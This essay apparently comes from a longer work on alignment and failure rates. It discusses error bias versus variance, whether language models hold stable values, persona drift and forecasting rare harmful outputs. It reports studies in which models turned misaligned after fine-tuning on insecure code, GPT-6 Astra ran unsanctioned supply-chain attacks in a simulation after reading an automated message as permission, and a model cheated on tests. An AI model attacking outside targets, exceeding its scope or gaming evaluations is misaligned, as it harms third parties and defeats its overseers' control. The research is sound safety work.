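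The critic proposes a test to separate the three kinds of failure. The tester first repeats the instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If it persists, the tester prompts the agent to ask for more information, and if that helps, the agent was missing information. The critic counts any remaining failures as failures of values. The critic expects those to be rare and expects losing track to cause most failures in long tasks, but hasn't run the test. The three kinds roughly match Ivy's slip, Jonas's ignorance and Greta's indifference, and a measure that looks only at whether errors recur can't tell them apart.

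### A fraudster who throws dice

Petra runs a market stall. She rolls a ten-sided die under the counter for each customer and adds £10 to the bill if it shows a 1. Ivy, the pharmacist who picked up the wrong packet, also gets one bill in ten wrong, but she does so by mistyping at random, and she charges £10 too much as often as £10 too little.

| | Petra | Ivy |
|---|---|---|
| Average overcharge per sale | £1 | £0 |
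| Bias² per sale | 1 | 0 |
| Variance per sale | 9 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence, sale by sale | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected overcharge over 1,000 sales | £1,000 | £0 |
| Error-incoherence of the total over 1,000 sales | 0.009 | 1 |

Which kind of failure Petra exhibits depends on whether we examine single sales or her accounts for the year. On a single sale, nine tenths of her error is variance, and she looks almost as much of a hot mess as Ivy. But the squared bias of a total grows with the square of the number of sales, while the variance grows only in proportion to that number. Over 1,000 sales, her squared bias is 1,000,000 and her variance is 9,000, so her error for the year is nearly all bias.

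Suppose Petra then loses her die and instead cheats every customer whose receipt number ends in 7. Repeating a sale with the same receipt number would now give the same result every time. Her error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0, as though she had changed from the erratic agent into the stubborn one. But she is as dishonest as before, since she still wants the same money from the same proportion of customers.

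So how consistently an agent fails doesn't show whether it is to blame. Jonas misleads every customer about the painkiller, but he means well by all of them. Hägele and colleagues don't claim that random failures are blameless, but they do conclude that inconsistent failures are unlikely to come from pursuing any stable goal. Petra, however, has a stable goal and fails her customers inconsistently in order to reach it.

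A weaker version of their inference is defensible. A commenter on RobertM's critique argues that a capable agent with the wrong goal will usually do whatever best serves that goal, and so will fail in the same way each time, unless randomising serves it at least as well. Petra is an exception because she would soon lose her stall if she overcharged everyone, and her die leaves no pattern for an inspector to find. But a model has nothing obvious to gain by answering a chemistry question at random. In the tests that Hägele and colleagues used, variance is therefore some evidence that a model isn't consistently pursuing a wrong goal. It is much weaker evidence where an agent could benefit from being hard to catch.

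Voting doesn't distinguish the two women either. If nine Petras each threw their own die, and the customer paid the price that most of them asked, only about one customer in 1,100 would overpay, but none of the Petras would be any more honest. If all nine used the same die, customers would overpay as often as they do with one Petra.

If alignment depends on intent, Petra is misaligned with her customers even on days when the die never shows a 1, while Ivy is aligned with hers even on days when she mistypes. If it depends on conduct, both fail. A customer who has overpaid by £10 can't tell from the loss alone which of them he is dealing with. He would have to learn what makes the errors more or less frequent. An inspector beside the stall would stop Petra's errors but might make Ivy nervous enough to mistype more, while a better keypad would reduce only Ivy's errors.

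## Whether a language model has values stable enough to be aligned

Petra the fraudster and Ivy the pharmacist are about equally likely to overcharge someone on a single sale, and we tell them apart by what they want. Judging a language model this way assumes that it wants or values something. Some people reject this assumption because a model can give opposite moral verdicts on different days, or change its verdict when someone rephrases the question. They conclude that it has no values to align.

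This objection conflates random sampling, which varies the answers to a single prompt, with sensitivity to wording, which even a deterministic model can have. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with deterministic decoding. The models often answered a question correctly but got a paraphrase of it wrong. Such a model still has some mathematical ability, though it is unreliable. Sensitivity to wording alone therefore doesn't show that a model has no values.

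### Three claims about a model's values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who took £20 from the petty cash. In seven of ten fresh samples, it advises her to report him, and in the other three it advises her to talk to him first. There are at least three ways to interpret this.

The first claim is that the model has no values. In its most plausible form, the claim is that each type of question triggers a separate habit, and that nothing connects these habits with each other or with how the model acts. Such a model could still answer a questionnaire very consistently.

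The second is that the model has many sets of values, one for each character it can play. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, describes a language model as a non-deterministic simulator that can play an unlimited number of characters. Many characters fit the text at the start of a conversation, and each token the model samples rules some of them out. The model is therefore more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script. On this view, a strict manager may have given seven of the answers about the petty cash and a forgiving friend the other three.

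The third view is that the model has one set of values and expresses it with noise, as people do in random utility models. If so, the model slightly favours reporting the colleague.

| Claim | Fresh samples of one prompt | Reworded questions | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | Any consistency is specific to one type of question | Changes of format matter as much as changes of substance | Answers follow the latest text |
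| Many sets of values | Answers fall into groups that each fit one character | Answers change when the new words suggest another character | The model keeps to one character until something shifts it to another |
| Noisy values | Answers vary mainly when the options are nearly tied | Only close cases change, in no particular direction | The ranking of options stays the same |

The second and third claims can predict the same failure rate but different patterns of failure, and the difference matters to users. Suppose all conversations have ten answers. One model plays a swindler in 1% of conversations and lies in every answer there, while another has a 1% chance of lying in any given answer. Both lie in 1% of their answers, but 9.6% of conversations with the second model contain a lie, compared with 1% for the first. Once the first model has lied, it will lie in every remaining answer of that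 conversation, while the second still has only a 1% chance of lying in its next answer.

### The dispute over forced choices

Early studies disagreed about how consistent models were. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire that many researchers had given to models. Models answered differently when they weren't forced to pick an option, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing a choice and with paraphrasing. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

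Two studies from 2025 reached almost opposite conclusions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and usually took ten samples per prompt at temperature 1. They then fitted a random utility model to the choices.

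Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences among three outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predicted those choices better in larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings of outcomes stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, the phrasing or the labels on the options, and rankings obtained at different temperatures correlated above 0.99.

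Some of these values looked alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this result by varying the answer options. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had that as a fifth, middle option. Khan and colleagues infer that such answers come largely from the question format and don't reveal stable preferences.

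Their result is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but not for the claim that it has values. Choosing "No preference" every time is consistent, and someone who thought all lives equal would do the same. Such a person might also lean slightly one way if forced to choose. A defender of Mazeika and colleagues, who note that the model may deny the preference if asked outright, could reply that the neutral option only hides a real bias. To settle this, we would need to see whom the model favours when it allocates something.

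The ten-to-one exchange rate could also come from a small difference in how the model values two nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to each country, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap/a), where gap is the difference in b. A gap of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 when a is 1, but about 10 when a is 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one nationality, or that the number of people saved has little effect on its preferences.

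The two studies also treat the order of the options differently. When two outcomes ranked close together, some models always chose "A", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and they average the choices over both orders, which turns it into a 50–50 split. The averaged choices fitted a single ranking better, which supports their interpretation. But a user sees the options in only one order, and the answer she gets may depend on it.

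Most of the instability that Khan and colleagues report comes from changes in how they asked the questions, not from random sampling, because they set the temperature to zero for their main experiments. They gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is low because it is only about a third of a step on the four-point scale, and country averages differ much less than individual people do. The comparison also doesn't show how much the same people's answers would have moved if someone had reversed the order for them.

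### What happens when only the sample changes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variation in the same models. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. The temperature was 0.4.

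Each model judged every unaltered dilemma three times. GPT-4.1's verdict varied on 3.9% of dilemmas, Claude's on 6.2%, Qwen's on 9.8% and DeepSeek's on 13.4%, so random sampling left most verdicts unchanged. Later edits were most likely to change a model's verdict on the dilemmas where its repeated verdicts had varied most, as one would expect if these were close cases.

Other work also finds that sampling matters mainly in close cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from repeated choices, including choices between investments. The order of a model's preferences was relatively stable but their strength wasn't, and this instability showed only when the model was nearly indifferent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured how often four models chose actions reflecting each of a set of values, and found no detectable difference across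 three temperatures.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of questions or work tasks at temperature 1, and each model had to start on the one it picked. More capable models had stronger preferences. Their preferences between questions were also less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (the frequency of such cycles had a correlation of −0.67 with capability).

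Some of this trend reflects position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and was no longer distinguishable from zero for work tasks. They still prefer the figures for all the models, because circular preferences are incoherent whether or not position bias caused them. They treat order effects more strictly than Mazeika and colleagues do, and their approach is more useful for someone who has to rely on a single answer.

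*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger swings, with two models giving inconsistent answers to over half of the queries in five runs at temperature 0.2. But the task, predicting which emoji went with a social media message, has little to do with values, and someone could be very bad at it and still have firm views on moral questions such as lying.

These results count against the simplest version of the objection, that a model's moral answers are mostly due to chance, but not yet against the more plausible version, that a model has a separate habit for each type of question. Testing the second version requires varying the type of question.

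### What happens when the wording changes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another model to rewrite the dilemmas while keeping the conflict the same, and also changed the instructions. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's usual one.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
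| The story retold from another point of view or without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, which operators use for standing instructions | 22.5% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The story alone, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the effect of trivial edits to be within the noise, since the four models failed to repeat themselves on 8.3% of dilemmas on average. But that figure counts a dilemma if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas the 7.5% compares one new run with the usual verdict. If a dilemma has two possible verdicts, one fresh run will differ from the usual verdict only between a third and two thirds as often as three runs will fail to agree. On that basis, sampling alone would change about 3% to 6% of verdicts, so trivial edits probably have a small effect of their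 own.

The other changes clearly affect verdicts more than sampling does, and some push them in a particular direction. Retelling the story moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither. When the models received only the story, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Noise around one set of values wouldn't shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the usual instructions bring out a "moral judge" that isn't the model's default, which sounds much like Shanahan and colleagues' account of characters.

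Part of the fall has a more ordinary explanation. A tactful friend who thinks you behaved badly may offer sympathy and advice if you ask for something other than her verdict, even though her opinion of you hasn't changed. Some of the apparent changes may also be classification errors, because another model had to infer a verdict from each free answer. Two people who classified a sample of the answers agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time.

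Verdicts in close cases were again much less stable. When the researchers altered the story, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers changed the instructions. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

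*Knowing But Not Doing* found that rewording prompts changed how models described their own values on a questionnaire more than it changed their choices in concrete scenarios. Across five versions of each prompt, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% and choices varied by 2.5%. Studies that rely on questionnaires may therefore make models look less stable than they are when making decisions.

### How people compare

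People's moral judgements also depend on how a case is presented. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed people on ambiguous scenarios, and 56.8% of their choices initially favoured breaking a rule. Emotional details, details about relationships and details about consequences each raised that share significantly. Moore and colleagues found that their 165 human subjects, like fine-tuned models, were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights. *Knowing But Not Doing* tested models and people with the same measures and found that the values both groups declared were only weakly related to the values they acted on. If a relation this weak means that models have no values, it means the same for most people.

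Zhang and colleagues make a less fair comparison. They represented the answers of 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in terms of ten basic values, such as power and tradition. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country. But the variation within a country mostly reflects differences between people, which would exist even if each person's values were fixed. The figures for models also combine variation from sampling with variation across 625 scenarios.

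We also cannot compare the models' repeated verdicts with those of the people who changed about half their ratings of dilemmas within a week. The dilemmas and scales were different, and the people had a week to forget, reflect or change their mood, whereas a model begins each run in the same state. None of these studies shows whether a person or a current model is more likely to reverse a verdict when nothing else has changed.

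### Characters and long conversations

A language model can play characters with different preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) instructed models to take on several personas, including an evil one that tended to prefer the tasks the ordinary assistant avoided. Using only the assistant persona, they also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from its internal activity. The probe still predicted the choices of other personas, including the evil one. The researchers could also change what these personas chose by shifting the model's activity along the probe's direction.

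The characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms that produce preferences, even when their preferences are opposite. This refines the second claim more than it refutes it, since an actor also uses one brain to play both a saint and a murderer.

Alignment depends on how easily a model leaves its usual persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects, with another model playing the user. Three models stayed close to their assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing. They moved far from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are self-aware, although nobody was trying to provoke them.

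Long work sessions can also cause drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at different points in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Values may be steadier than tone, since Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's preferences barely changed as the amount of programming text before the question grew.

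*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold for 100 turns. Each model drifted back towards its own default style, with the sarcastic personas becoming less hostile and the cold ones warmer. If models had no settled character, one would expect this drift to have no direction. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that models playing people with different degrees of ADHD described themselves in the same way throughout 18 turns, although observers saw the persona fade. Asking a model to describe itself is therefore a poor way to detect drift.

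A model's default style can pull it back from a bad character as well as from a good one, so developers have reason to care what the default is. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that the "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from its training text. In character training, developers try to specify this character better by describing the one they want, often in a document called a constitution, and training the model to behave accordingly.

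*Open Character Training* (2025) used 11 personas to compare this method with instructing a model to play a character. When prompts tried to make the models break character, the instructed models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models were more likely to stay in character. So training can change a model's default character, while instructing it to play a temporary role doesn't.

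Further training can partly undo a model's trained character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded models with trained characters for behaviour that their constitutions forbid. Some of the character survived, but the models still learned to break their rules, even when the training continued to reward them for following the constitution. When they answered harmful requests, they also produced more motivated reasoning, meaning arguments to justify what they were doing. A trained character is thus fairly stable while the model's weights stay the same, but much less so when developers train the model further for something else.

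On this evidence, the second and third claims are each partly right. When a model stays in one character and answers one kind of question, it behaves much like someone with noisy values. When the prompt or the conversation leads it to take on another character, its answers can change in ways that noise doesn't explain.

### Whether conduct alone can be aligned

Someone could accept all of this and still say the question of values doesn't matter. Regret, for example, depends only on conduct and its results. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise assesses alignment from models' observable choices, but acknowledges that these can't show the mechanisms inside. Wang and colleagues similarly define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

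This view answers the original objection well. Suppose a housing charity uses a model to advise tenants, and the model blames a tenant for a dispute if she tells the story herself but not if her sister tells it. The charity can call this a failure without deciding whether the model has values, because the charity's standard requires the same advice in both cases. Sensitivity to wording is then a form of misalignment, and an agent can't be misaligned unless the concept of alignment applies to it.

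The usual reply is that the charity can test only some of the situations its tenants will describe. To predict the model's answers in the rest, the charity needs to know what the answers have in common, and a description of the model's values would supply this. Mazeika and colleagues argue on similar grounds that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough as AI systems become more autonomous. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites several studies that found that explaining values to a model in training generalises better than giving it rules or examples.

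Tests of conduct can also miss a disposition because they measure the wrong behavior. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They estimated the effect at −310 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A tester who checked only whether the answers were honest would not discover this avoidance, but the tenants might notice it if the model were free to choose which of their questions to answer.

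But a list of a model's values helps predict what the model will do only if the list holds in new kinds of situation, and the results so far are mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models on four subjects, including countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Yet when Wang and colleagues tried to use these preferences to get the models to perform tasks better, they found no reliable effect.

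*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about their preferences and used the answers to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Errors about the other player's money and the environment varied by game and model.

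People are also hard to predict from a few of their values. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups using fewer dimensions. The results were close to chance with one or two dimensions but good with most of them, both for real survey data and for models playing people from those countries. An evaluator who knows how a model treats questions about honesty shouldn't expect to know how it treats questions about authority.

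Defenders of the conduct-only view can therefore accept that the charity needs some general description of the model but deny that it must describe inner values. A record of the model's dispositions would be enough, if it came from situations like the ones the model will face. For a model that answers tenants' questions, the charity can collect this record by varying the narrator, the wording and the length of the conversation, and repeating each test several times. If the model will also negotiate with landlords and spend the charity's money, its answers to questions are much weaker evidence, and the charity would have to test it on those tasks too.

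## How rare failure must be for an agent to count as aligned

The housing charity's tests might show that its model gives harmful advice to one tenant in 10,000, but they can't show whether that is rare enough. If an agent that might fail can still be aligned, someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. A rate that looks tiny for one conversation can mean many failures across a whole service.

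### One in 10,000, many times over

If an agent fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, it gets through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001, the figures are:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
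| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

We expect one failure on average in ten thousand uses, but a failure isn't certain, because the average includes a 26% chance of two or more.

These figures are the same whether the randomness is in the model or in its users. If each tenant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking a question that a deterministic model always fails on, the model also has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 10,000 tenants.

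### What a clean test rules out

Before launch, the charity might run 3,000 realistic conversations and find no harmful advice. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then the rate p at which this result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.000998, or about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n after n runs without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

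The bound means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. This doesn't make the rate 95% likely to be below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test. If the charity had seen one failure in the 3,000 runs, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

A bound of 0.1% is not very reassuring. A model that failed at that rate would harm ten out of 10,000 tenants on average, and would almost certainly harm at least one. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the charity would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

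The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones. In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document for its new flagship model. It acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful misses information, because two prompts that both got harmless answers may differ in how likely they are to produce harmful ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses in one sample may still have an elicitation probability of 0.01.

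They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. They assume that, for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

In a made-up example, an evaluator has 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. The natural logarithm of the probability halves in size, from −9.2 to −4.6, between the one-in-100 level and the one-in-1,000 level. The method assumes that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

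| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | Forecast |

No prompt in her test would produce a bad answer more than 1% of the time, but she should expect a service that receives 100,000 prompts to get one that produces a bad answer about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with similar success. But they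 never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, they drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, and nobody adapted a prompt after seeing it fail.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each and found that estimates from 30% of the prompts reliably predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the model and the kind of prompt.

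Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the method underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. They show that this will happen when real use contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably not include one, while ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred. No forecast from common prompts can succeed when a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

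Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They trained small models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The trained model can still fail, but its failures are easier to anticipate, which is part of what people wanted from determinism. Schwarzer and Niekum haven't yet tried this on the largest models.

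### Misaligned one time in five

Researchers already call models misaligned based on how often they give bad answers, usually without saying what rate would be low enough. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A later version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

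Most of the trained GPT-4o's answers were therefore acceptable, but few people would object to calling it misaligned. Its bad answers were very bad, and the original model's record shows that they were avoidable. But the failure rate depends on the cutoff for failure. Another model scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. A cutoff of 50 would have produced the same rate or a higher one. Anyone who calls a model misaligned because it fails too often therefore has to decide how bad an answer must be to count as a failure, as well as how many failures are too many.

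### How GPT-6 Astra treated outsiders in a simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more alarming rate in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity exercises with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. The researchers tested whether a model would attack outsiders' software, which nobody had asked it to do. Everything was simulated, so no one was harmed.

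*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Souly and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound for their scenarios because some runs ended before the model could finish. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, and a model that sometimes attacks may not do so in a small number of runs. Zero attacks in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

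The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers wrote to be likely to bring out attacks on people, with the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour switched off, so it is not the rate at which Astra attacks people in ordinary use. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed the attack in 4 of 49 runs. Allowing for chance, the true rate in those ten scenarios with the added sentence could be from about 2% to 20%.

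Astra may also have behaved worse because it suspected it was in a simulation, which it sometimes gave as its reason. Souly and colleagues think this could explain part of the difference between models but doesn't fully excuse Astra's behavior. Astra attacked some targets that it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was false. For example, it once dismissed a 64-character code as fake on the grounds that it had 63 characters.

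The ranking reverses in a different set of situations. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, describes a simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. Both rankings can be correct. Like Omar, who is honest except when he cashes up, Astra may be more dependable in everyday tasks and more dangerous when it is stuck on a hard one.

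The rate also depends on which behaviour we count. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outsiders in these simulations, but The Decoder reports that in another set of AISI tests it cheated in 11.4% of runs by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. Saying that a model "fails 6% of the time" is therefore incomplete without naming the behaviour, the situations and the safeguards.

### Zero, and Carlsmith's two standards

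The strictest standard is that failure must be impossible. The argument from guarantee rests on this standard, but no finite number of clean runs could show that a chatbot meets it. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes full from practical alignment in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system is fully aligned if it wouldn't behave in a misaligned way on any input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. It is practically aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it will in fact receive. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and he counts behaviour as misaligned only if it arises from a problem with the system's objectives, so a slip like Ivy's would not count.

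Practical alignment requires much less than full alignment, and an operator can help a system achieve it by controlling the system's inputs. But the concept suits non-deterministic agents poorly. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of misaligned behaviour on each of 10,000 inputs, it has a 37% chance of never misbehaving and so being practically aligned. If two identical copies received the same inputs, one could be practically aligned and the other not. We also couldn't know whether a model was practically aligned until it was retired.

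We could instead require a high probability that the system will never misbehave during its whole period of use. The acceptable failure rate then depends on how much people use the system. For a 99% chance of no failure in a billion uses, the probability of failure per use must be at most about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, supporting such a claim by testing alone would take 300 billion runs without a failure.

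### A rate that depends on the harm

Most people would tolerate failures more often if the failures did less damage. The housing charity might accept that its model gives one tenant in 100 the wrong opening hours. With 10,000 tenants a year, about 100 would make a wasted journey. If the charity wants the model's advice to make someone lose their home no more than once a century on average, the model can give such advice to at most one tenant in a million.

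Engineers have long set standards this way. European guidance for certifying large aeroplanes allows a fault that significantly increases the crew's workload to have a probability of about one in 100,000 per flight hour, and a catastrophic fault to have a probability of one in a billion. Manufacturers can't fly a billion hours before selling an aeroplane, so they calculate these probabilities from the known failure rates of parts and from backup systems that fail independently. Nobody can yet divide a language model's judgement into parts with known failure rates. The charity would need three million clean conversations to show by testing alone that it had met its standard for lost homes.

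Scaling the acceptable failure rate to the severity of the harm works well for accidents but less well for deliberate wrongs. Imagine two pharmacists. One accidentally gives a fatal dose to one customer in 100,000. The other never makes mistakes but deliberately poisons one customer in a million. Customers are ten times safer with the second pharmacist, yet hardly anyone would say she was aligned with their interests. This is partly because we can't trust her to keep to one in a million, but I doubt that a guarantee would change many people's minds.

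So the failure rate we tolerate depends on what causes the failures as well as how much harm they do. Astra's failures don't look like simple slips. In the ten most provocative scenarios, it asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs, and always received the same automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. It also attacked some targets after classifying them as out of scope. A better keypad would help Ivy but wouldn't help here, whether or not Astra has intentions like the poisoner's.

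### As good as a well-behaved person

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the American engineer Ali Minai argues that a universally aligned machine is no more realistic than a universally aligned human. He thinks we should expect no more of a generally intelligent machine than we expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. The best we can achieve, in his view, is an agent whose behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, even if other behaviour would be better.

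Minai argues that a useful general agent, such as a robot that looks after people in a nursing home, has to cope with situations nobody foresaw, so it must be able to form its own plans. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. It would also keep learning, which could change its values, and the people around it would disagree about what is acceptable. He concludes that making such an agent more capable requires giving up some safety. This argument, which doesn't rely on randomness, supports his claim that perfect alignment is unattainable. But it doesn't establish how much imperfection to accept, because "almost always" could mean 99% or 99.9999%.

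People in the die-rolling experiments took about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying, and most of them probably thought of themselves as honest. But the human standard is sometimes strict. A security consultant who attacked uninvolved companies in 29% of her assignments, or in 6%, would soon lose her job and might go to prison. Souly and colleagues compared Astra only with other models, so we don't know how often professionals would do the same under similar pressure, though the figure is probably far below 6%.

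### Whether a human failure rate can carry over

A careful adviser might give seriously harmful advice once in a million answers. If she answers 50 questions a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, she will answer 500,000 questions and have a 61% chance of never giving such advice. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At the same rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day would give seriously harmful advice about 1,000 times a day.

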